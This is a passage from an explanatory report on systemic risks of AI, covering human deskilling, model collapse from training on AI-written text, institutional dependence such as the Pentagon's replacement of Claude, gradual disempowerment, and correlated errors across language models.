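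*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the second experiment, 585 adults worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away without warning. On the last three problems, people who had lost the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so this last difference may partly reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

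Other studies had similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar code library less well than those without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. This is weaker evidence, because people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for help.

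The largest study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), followed students outside the laboratory, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, study time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students, but hardly changed among ten-year-olds.

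College students' odds of answering a word problem correctly in a supervised test also fell by 25% relative to the graph problems, though the plausible range is wide, from 2% to 44%. But in unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

These results concern individual learning. They connect to the model because a student who skips her algebra homework may later have less to contribute to shared knowledge, even though skipping it removes nothing from what is already known. The study also can't establish how strongly people respond to a lower reward for learning. At the 4% response needed for a trap, AI would have had to reduce the reward by only about 8% to explain the 27% fall in study time. AI that can solve nearly every word problem may well have reduced it by more, which would suggest a weaker response and no trap. But students still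 have to pass supervised exams, so much of the reward may remain.

### Looking for a threshold

None of this evidence shows that a threshold exists. Stack Overflow comes closest to the expected pattern because its decline sped up. Questions fell by 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. A feedback loop could explain the acceleration, if experts left as questions became scarcer and the remaining users then waited longer for answers. But AI was also improving and spreading during those years, and that alone could have produced the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether users would come back if AI became less useful.

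Even if the site did tip into collapse, the reasoning programmers did there could continue elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point out that it may now happen in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it. Outsiders would still lose access to it, but that would be a smaller loss than if nobody did the reasoning at all.

The studies of learning are poorly suited to finding a threshold. The main estimates from ALEKS are based on the assumption that AI's effect grows steadily from quarter to quarter, so they can't show a jump, although the separate quarterly figures also show a gap that widens gradually. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that most large datasets on AI use contain no measure of learning, while experiments that do measure it have had at most about a thousand participants. Those experiments are also too short for one group's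 lost learning to affect what the next group can learn.

Kallel and El Louadi propose a more direct test. If a field has passed the threshold, AI's advice in that field should eventually get worse, because it draws on knowledge that people have stopped adding to. Programming should be among the first fields where this happens, yet AI became much better at programming while activity on Stack Overflow collapsed. This is evidence against the model in programming, but weaker evidence against it in other fields. A computer can run code to check whether it works, which lets AI learn without human explanations. In medicine or law, which have no such quick check, a decline in human contributions could take much longer to affect AI's advice.

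## What happens when AI learns from AI-written text

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and earlier models now generate much of that text. If each generation of models adds its own errors to the text the next one learns from, later models could get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. This is a decline in the AI models themselves, unlike knowledge collapse, which follows when people put less effort into learning.

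### How rare cases disappear

A model's output is a sample of what it has learned, and samples can miss rare things. Suppose a fact appears once in a training set, and a model with no other flaws writes a new set of the same size. The fact has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new set, whether the set holds a thousand documents or a trillion. For a fact that appears ten times, the chance is about 0.005%. A model trained only on the new set cannot learn a fact that is missing from it, and neither can any later model trained only on that model's output.

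Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if models keep training on earlier models' output for long enough, all but one possible outcome disappears. Models also make errors because they cannot represent everything in their data and their training is imperfect, and these errors can compound too.

The paper, published in *Nature*, brought model collapse wide attention, mainly through an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia text, then had it write a continuation of every passage to create a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The first model scored 34, and models trained without any of the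 original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. The paper calls the defects "irreversible", and a model trained only on its predecessors' output cannot recover what they lost, but a developer who still has the original text can train a new model on it.

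### Why keeping the old data changes the result

Most early studies assumed that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the output is added to the earlier data instead. The paper works out the answer exactly for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns its weights from real but noisy data. It then generates new data, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from.

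Let E be the first model's error, beyond the noise that no model could predict. After n generations the error is:

- E × n if new data replace the old, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved.
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the old data stay.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the old data are kept, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total, so its noise shifts the model's weights a tenth as far as it would if the model trained on that batch alone. Error is proportional to the square of that shift, so the batch adds a hundredth of E.

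The table shows the error as a multiple of E, calculated from these formulas. The middle column shows an intermediate case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered, in which developers discard the old data but generate a larger artificial dataset each time.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger AI-written datasets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
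| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Even the worst column shows no tipping point. Each generation adds the same amount of error as the one before, so the decline does not speed up as errors accumulate.

Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on short children's stories. Later models predicted the original kind of story less well when the researchers replaced the old data with model output each time, but did as well as the first model or better when they kept the old data. Larger artificial datasets slowed the decline but did not stop it, so the benefit of keeping the old data does not come just from having more text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment shows that a chain of models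 can stay close to its starting point, but not that it preserves the full variety of human writing.

Keeping the old data worked less well for images. In a test on photographs of faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, it constructs artificial cases in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast even though all the old data remain.

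### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under some, any increase in average error is collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. Still others concern the loss of rare cases or the appearance of things that were never in the real data.

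Two teams can therefore disagree about the same result. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that keeping data prevents collapse.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about how much synthetic data causes collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier work that enough human data prevents collapse, but that a small, fixed proportion of human data may not be enough. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on data that was up to half synthetic. Modest proportions of synthetic data worked, and larger models tolerated more.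 However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models made collapse worse.

The source of the synthetic text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model draws on stable data. It collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from models that lack such data.

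Schaeffer and colleagues gave the most weight to studies that resemble how companies train models. They concluded that average performance is unlikely to collapse, but that models will lose some rare cases, though nobody knows how many or how fast. They also calculated that in Shumailov's simplest model, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, because the stock of human text is so large. Rare facts, however, can vanish in the first generation no matter how large the dataset is.

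### How much of the web AI now writes

An often-repeated forecast was that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes this forecast to a 2022 Europol report. The actual share is much lower, though estimates vary with what researchers count.

| Source | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in a web archive, August 2026 | About 24% |
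| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the same archive, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About half |

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest figure for all pages and corrects for detection software's mistakes. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts the pages that one detector flagged, which may partly explain why its figure is lower. Estimates for new material are higher because most of the web predates ChatGPT. They come from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) and from the research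 firm Graphite, whose count is reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

The trend is also unclear. In Graphite's count, AI's share of new articles has hardly changed since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. Both can be true, since a constant flow of new AI-written pages still raises their share of the total. The faster growth matters because some proofs that keeping data prevents collapse hold only if the output of AI text doesn't grow too steeply.

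AI text is most common on the sites that developers can probably avoid most easily. It appears on about 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, compared with 11.6% on the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Developers can also filter their data, and they still have text from before 2022. Newcomers without that older text are worse off, which Shumailov and colleagues expected to give an advantage to the first companies to collect web text.

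### Whether leading models have got worse

On average, leading models are getting better at predicting text, and the improvement has accelerated. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how well 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict a fixed set of OpenAI's code held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) reports that the prediction error, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If AI text on the web were ruining new models, this error should have levelled off or risen.

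This is strong evidence against a general collapse but weak evidence about rare cases. A model can improve on average while getting worse at a minor language or an obscure disease, and code differs from most of what people write. Checking for such losses would require companies to publish the same measurements for uncommon subjects and languages.

Models can also improve in ways that don't depend on web text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error after their initial training but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, these rewards give the model information that earlier models' writing did not contain.

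### When the loop runs through people

AI text can also reach the next model through people who read it and then write in a similar way. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023, and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" was nearly three times as frequent. Both habits are common enough across chatbots that one detector looks for them. But some of these pages were written by AI, so the figures do not measure how much people's own writing has changed, and similar punctuation need not mean similar ideas.

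There is some evidence that content is converging too. Schaeffer and colleagues consider loss of diversity a more immediate problem than collapse, and cite a study by Padmakumar and He (2024) in which people wrote essays with and without AI. Different people's essays were more alike when written with a model tuned with human feedback, but not when written with an untuned one. This suggests that the tuning can narrow what people write even if no model trains on another's output.

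Peterson argued earlier that such narrowing could cause "knowledge collapse", a loss of variety in what people know. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, he reasons that language models tend to produce typical answers, and that people will settle for these if doing so is easier than looking further. In his simulation, people choose between traditional methods and a discounted AI-assisted one. With a 20% discount, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. This figure depends on the simulation's default settings and is not an estimate for any real society. The simulation also includes a damping feedback, since people can deliberately look for unusual knowledge when they think it is worthwhile.

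A theoretical paper by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, this time with Lin and Siderius, examines what happens when an AI keeps learning from beliefs that it has helped to shape. In the model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, everyone starts with one piece of evidence about some fact and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. An AI "aggregator" combines everyone's beliefs into one answer, which people also take into account. At each step the answer changes like this:

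new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

The population is split into a majority and a minority, and people listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's evidence gets too much weight even without AI. When ρ is low, the AI updates quickly, learns these distorted beliefs and feeds them back to the population.

The table shows an example calculated from the paper's equations. The majority is two thirds of the population, so its evidence should get 67% of the weight in what everyone ends up believing. People are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other group, and the AI weights everyone's beliefs equally.

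| How much people rely on the AI | Majority's weight without AI | With a fast AI (ρ near 0) | With a slow AI (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 20% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| Majority 1%, minority 50% | 78% | 86% | 69% |

The slow AI brings the result closer to 67% in both rows. The fast AI improves the result if both groups rely on it equally but worsens it if mainly the minority does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ρ is above a certain value, some range of training weights improves learning for every plausible level of segregation and pattern of reliance, but no such range exists when ρ is below that value.

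This threshold is not a tipping point. In the paper's formula, what people end up believing changes smoothly with ρ, so an AI that updates slightly faster causes no sudden change. Past the threshold, one design is no longer guaranteed to help everywhere. Slow updating is not a remedy by itself, because an AI trained mostly on the majority's views makes learning worse at any speed. The paper finds that separate AI systems, each trained on the beliefs of people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, always do better than no AI. That result assumes those people also rely on the system more than others do.

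This model assumes that people receive no new evidence after the start. Model collapse looked inevitable under a similar assumption, that developers discard their old data. In both cases, nothing outside the loop can correct its errors. People actually keep observing the world, and developers keep their old data. The mathematics of model collapse was right, but no major developer is known to train models the way it assumed, so anyone assessing a predicted collapse should check whether its conditions hold in practice.

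Those conditions are more likely to hold for new subjects. An archive from 2022 contains nothing about a disease that doctors first identify in 2027. If AI writes most of the early text about it, developers will have no older human record to fall back on, and later models will depend on doctors continuing to publish what they see.

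## When institutions can no longer work without AI

A hospital that uses AI to read breast scans can switch it off as long as it still has enough radiologists who are practised at reading them. If the radiologists have left, the hospital has to keep the AI even if it gets worse or its price rises. This dependence can build gradually, and people may not notice it until the AI fails.

### How dependence builds

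Dependence usually starts with a real benefit. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, as Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI. A hospital has good reason to adopt such a tool, and may spend more and get worse results if it refuses.

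CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes how competition adds to the pressure to automate. Companies that don't automate may lose business to those that do, and states that hold back may lose influence. Each step towards AI also makes it harder to turn back, because staff and manual procedures start to look like a needless expense and managers cut them. Removing the AI then means rebuilding what they cut, and when something goes wrong, buying more AI is often cheaper.

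Competition creates a tipping point only if going back to human staff costs more than keeping them would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's staff handle claims for $5 each and an AI service charges $2. The insurer switches and closes the department. Reopening it would add $3 per claim for hiring and training, so the insurer returns to human staff only if the AI's price passes $8. At $6 it keeps using AI, although it would never have switched at that price. Between $5 and $8, the insurer's choice depends on whether it has already switched, which is the same hysteresis as in the pasture.

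AI can also create work that only AI can keep up with. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draft, March 2026) describes government agencies that receive more AI-written submissions than their officials can read. Such an agency can let a backlog grow, which is reversible. If it instead buys an AI to read the submissions and lets the officials go, it clears the backlog but loses the ability to read submissions without AI.

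### A threshold that stays hidden until an outage

As an illustration, suppose an office automates its work, and the amount its staff could still do by hand then falls by 20% a year because people leave, lose practice or never learn the job. Suppose also that half of the original workload is essential and can't wait.

| Years after automation | Work staff could do by hand | Essential work | What happens in a long outage |
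|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | Staff do all the essential work |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | Staff do all the essential work |
| 2 | 64 | 50 | Staff do all the essential work |
| 3 | 51 | 50 | Staff barely manage |
| 4 | 41 | 50 | 9 units of essential work go undone |

Early in the fourth year, the office can no longer do all its essential work manually. This doesn't show in its daily output, because the AI does the work on every normal day. The office may reach this point sooner if it takes on more work because AI is cheap. If the essential work also grows by 10% a year, manual capacity falls short early in the third year.

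Crossing this line is dangerous, but it is not a tipping point in itself. Nothing speeds up at 50 units, and an outage in year four would leave only 18% of the essential work undone. A manager who noticed the gap could also train people while the AI kept running.

There would be a tipping point only if losing skilled staff made it harder to replace them. This is plausible where experienced people train new ones. If staff can add a quarter to their capacity each year by training others, getting from 41 back to 50 takes about a year, but getting there from 10 takes more than seven. The office is trapped only when it has nobody left to teach the work and can't hire anyone who knows it. A single office can usually hire from others, but that won't help if they all automated at the same time.

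Short outages are a poor test of whether an institution can work without AI. ChatGPT failed for many users for hours in June 2025, but an office can often postpone a few hours' work even if nobody there could do it by hand. The office discovers that its staff can't do the work only when an outage lasts longer than essential tasks can wait.

### Whether skills fade

How soon an institution becomes unable to work without AI depends on how fast its staff lose their skills, and the best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where an AI tool for spotting growths was introduced at the end of 2021 and then switched on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the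 tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI. But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, soon after the centres introduced AI. The centres then had room for more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

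Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, and still found a decline. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's review of the study, Zhou (2025) thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. If doctors at the busier centres hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill.

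Two other results in the study are also reasons for caution. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than before it was introduced. Such tools have generally raised detection in randomized trials, so either lost skill cancelled out the benefit or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, a more serious type, found per examination hardly changed.

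Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter about the study that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

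A tipping point would also require that skills fail to return once the AI is gone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Norway by following 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

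Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since the doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their performance. If so, colonoscopy skills recover once doctors stop using AI, and there is no hysteresis. But the Norwegian result is too imprecise to settle this, because its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. All 13 had also performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it can't show what happens to doctors who have AI from their first day.

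Few other studies have tested how doctors perform without AI after they have become used to it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence on reliance comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But airline pilots also train regularly in simulators, which shows that an industry can automate much of its work and still pay to keep people able to do it manually.

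The more worrying evidence about programmers concerns skills they never acquire, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar code library. Such a gap could be harder to repair than the lack of practice of a doctor, who may only need some weeks without AI. A programmer who never learned to find bugs has to start from the beginning, with help from someone who knows how.

### What happened when the Pentagon removed Claude

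In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove an AI model that its staff relied on, Anthropic's Claude. Until early that year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Staff used it mainly to turn large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded the right to any lawful use. According to Fortune (2026), the department said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government allowed six months to phase out Claude.

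A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's networks, said that swapping models was simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The software, approvals and habits that had developed around Claude were harder to change. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

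A Reuters report from 19 March, carried by the radio station WDEZ, describes the early weeks. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude, so the company would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the change because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, expected that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

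The department finished sooner than that. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier, citing Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was more than a month past the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), so the switch took about seven months in all.

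The cost of the move is harder to establish because there appears to be no public total. Saunders called it substantial and said the department was also losing productivity. Michael said the move had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so this assessment is not neutral.

The department managed to remove Claude, though it took months of work, which is evidence that an institution can stop depending on a single AI supplier. The case is much weaker evidence about dependence on AI in general, because the department replaced Claude with other models. The staff who used spreadsheets are a better guide to how it would cope without any AI. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", and the department now uses several.

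In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that removing Chinese AI models from American companies would take years. The chairs want companies to stop using those models, and Saunders's estimate shows that such forecasts can be too pessimistic. But the Pentagon could order its own staff and contractors to act, while thousands of companies would each have to find and replace the models they use. Still, a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it while preparing a replacement, even if the supplier cuts off access to new versions.

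### What keeps a fallback alive

Competition among suppliers made the Pentagon's switch possible. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the designation. Competition also limits how much a supplier can charge customers who have closed their own departments. But it does nothing to preserve manual skills and may speed their loss, since a buyer who can always find another AI has less reason to keep people who can work without one.

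Rules on continuity have a similar gap. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have exit plans for suppliers of technology that supports critical functions. The plan can be to switch to another supplier, so a bank could comply fully without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.

Regular practice without AI addresses the gap. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods in which doctors work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well they do with and without it. In the office example, if practice slowed the loss of manual capacity from 20% to 5% a year, the office would reach the line in the fourteenth year instead of the fourth. The records would also show the office approaching the line. However, patients may get worse care during practice periods if the AI is useful.

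Requiring a person to approve each AI decision offers less protection than it seems to. Sánchez reports that doctors read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and that even physicians with training in AI followed bad advice. Approving decisions also takes less skill and time than making them. Suppose an official can approve 200 decisions a day but make only 20 unaided. Requiring approval keeps someone responsible for all 200, but without the AI, the official could make only a tenth of them.

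### Whether institutions would serve people they no longer need

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions may have less reason to serve people once they can work without them. A government that lives on income taxes has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and an army that needs soldiers has to keep them loyal. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their leverage, even if nobody intends this and no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI.

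According to this argument, the loss of influence reinforces itself, because people with less influence find it harder to obtain laws that protect their remaining roles, and institutions can then replace more of them with AI. CeSIA adds that the effects spread, because economic power shapes political decisions, which in turn affect culture. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues believe that the loss of leverage is already visible to some degree and does not require AI to replace human labour completely.

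Workers' leverage could also disappear more abruptly than their jobs. Suppose the staff of an office go on strike, and its managers give in only if essential work stops. If 50 of the office's 100 units of work are essential, the strike succeeds as long as AI can do fewer than 50 units by itself. Once AI can do 50, managers can wait out the strike, even though half the work still needs people.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out resistance, and also questions the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. Workers and voters could slow the technology itself if they resist early, while strikes and elections still have force. The same resistance would achieve less after they had lost that leverage.

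Institutions also serve people for reasons other than needing them. Many governments support pensioners and disabled people who do not work, because they have votes and legal rights and because others care what happens to them. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which only usefulness protects people. But these protections exist in societies where most working-age adults have jobs, so they are limited evidence about a society where few do.

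Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are less pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues in that they accept that AI could also make new kinds of institutions possible, by making it easier for people to take part and coordinate. They recommend that governments buy AI from a range of suppliers, partly because relying on one supplier can let the rules built into its model give the developer authority that belongs to elected officials. The Pentagon raised a similar objection to Anthropic's terms.

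The dispute also showed that people can still use their leverage to restrict AI. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own employees. It presumably listened to its employees partly because it needed them, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' premise. If their argument is right, such protests should become less effective as AI does more of the companies' own work.

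## When many systems rely on the same model and fail together

A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to the next hospital, unless that hospital's computers have failed for the same reason. In a correlated failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. This is more likely in an algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same variety.

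### Why sharing changes the worst day and not the average

In a hypothetical example, ten services each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 10⁻²⁰, so in practice it never happens. Now suppose a tenth of each service's failures come from a component that all ten share. That component fails on 0.1% of days and takes down every service, so all ten fail together about once every 1,000 days, or a little under three years.

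The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, one every ten days, so someone who only counted failures would see no change. Days without any failure would become slightly more common, from 90.4% to 91.3%, because more failures would fall on the same day.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general rule for m systems:

probability that all fail = π + (1 − π)·aᵐ

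Here π is the probability of a shared failure, and a is the probability that a system fails by itself at other times. As the number of systems grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not, so adding suppliers cannot bring the risk below π.

Sharing a model replaces some small shocks with a rare large one, which may be big enough to push a society over a dividing line. If one of ten equal hospitals loses its computers, the other nine can cover for it by taking 11% more patients each, but if all ten lose them at once, none can cover for the others. Sharing does not create a tipping point by itself, because joint failures rise only in proportion to the fraction of failures that are shared. If that fraction were a fifth instead of a tenth, all ten services would fail together on 0.2% of days instead of 0.1%.

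### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying from different AI companies reduces this risk only if their models fail on different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models tested both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

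More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common. The questions could explain part of this overlap, since Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and that better models may be more likely to choose them.

For a society that uses many models, how often all of them are wrong at once matters more. Chen measured this in 2026 with models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a smaller panel from seven model families.

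| Test | Models | Questions that every model got wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | Chen |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | Chen |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | Chen |
| Relations between sentences | 9 | 51 of 1,000 (5.1%) | Kohli |

If Kohli's nine models had made their errors independently, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 questions. Kohli uses the correlation between their errors to calculate a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models provide 2.2 effective votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, only slightly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Human annotators' errors were less correlated, giving 5.8 effective votes on the same measure.

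Chen's reassuring science result probably reflects the multiple-choice format. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would get a given question wrong would be less than one in a million. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the options, every model missed the same 10.

Chen also shows that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two, and all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. In the mathematics test, the pairwise correlations implied that all 67 models would fail together on about 2.3% of questions, less than half the actual share. The actual share is based on only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

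Some of these shared errors may come from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flaws in the test. Models also get the same questions wrong when those questions are hard, even if the models share no flaw. Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them, but it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

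### The same people rejected everywhere

Shared algorithms can also do harm without failing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate hiring algorithm, yet end up hiring worse employees overall.

In an invented example, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and only one applicant is outstanding. A firm's own recruiter ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either fails to rank her first, it ranks her too low to be hired.

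| What the firms use | Chance that one of them hires her |
|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 70% |
| Each uses its own recruiter | 75% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its recruiter | 85% |

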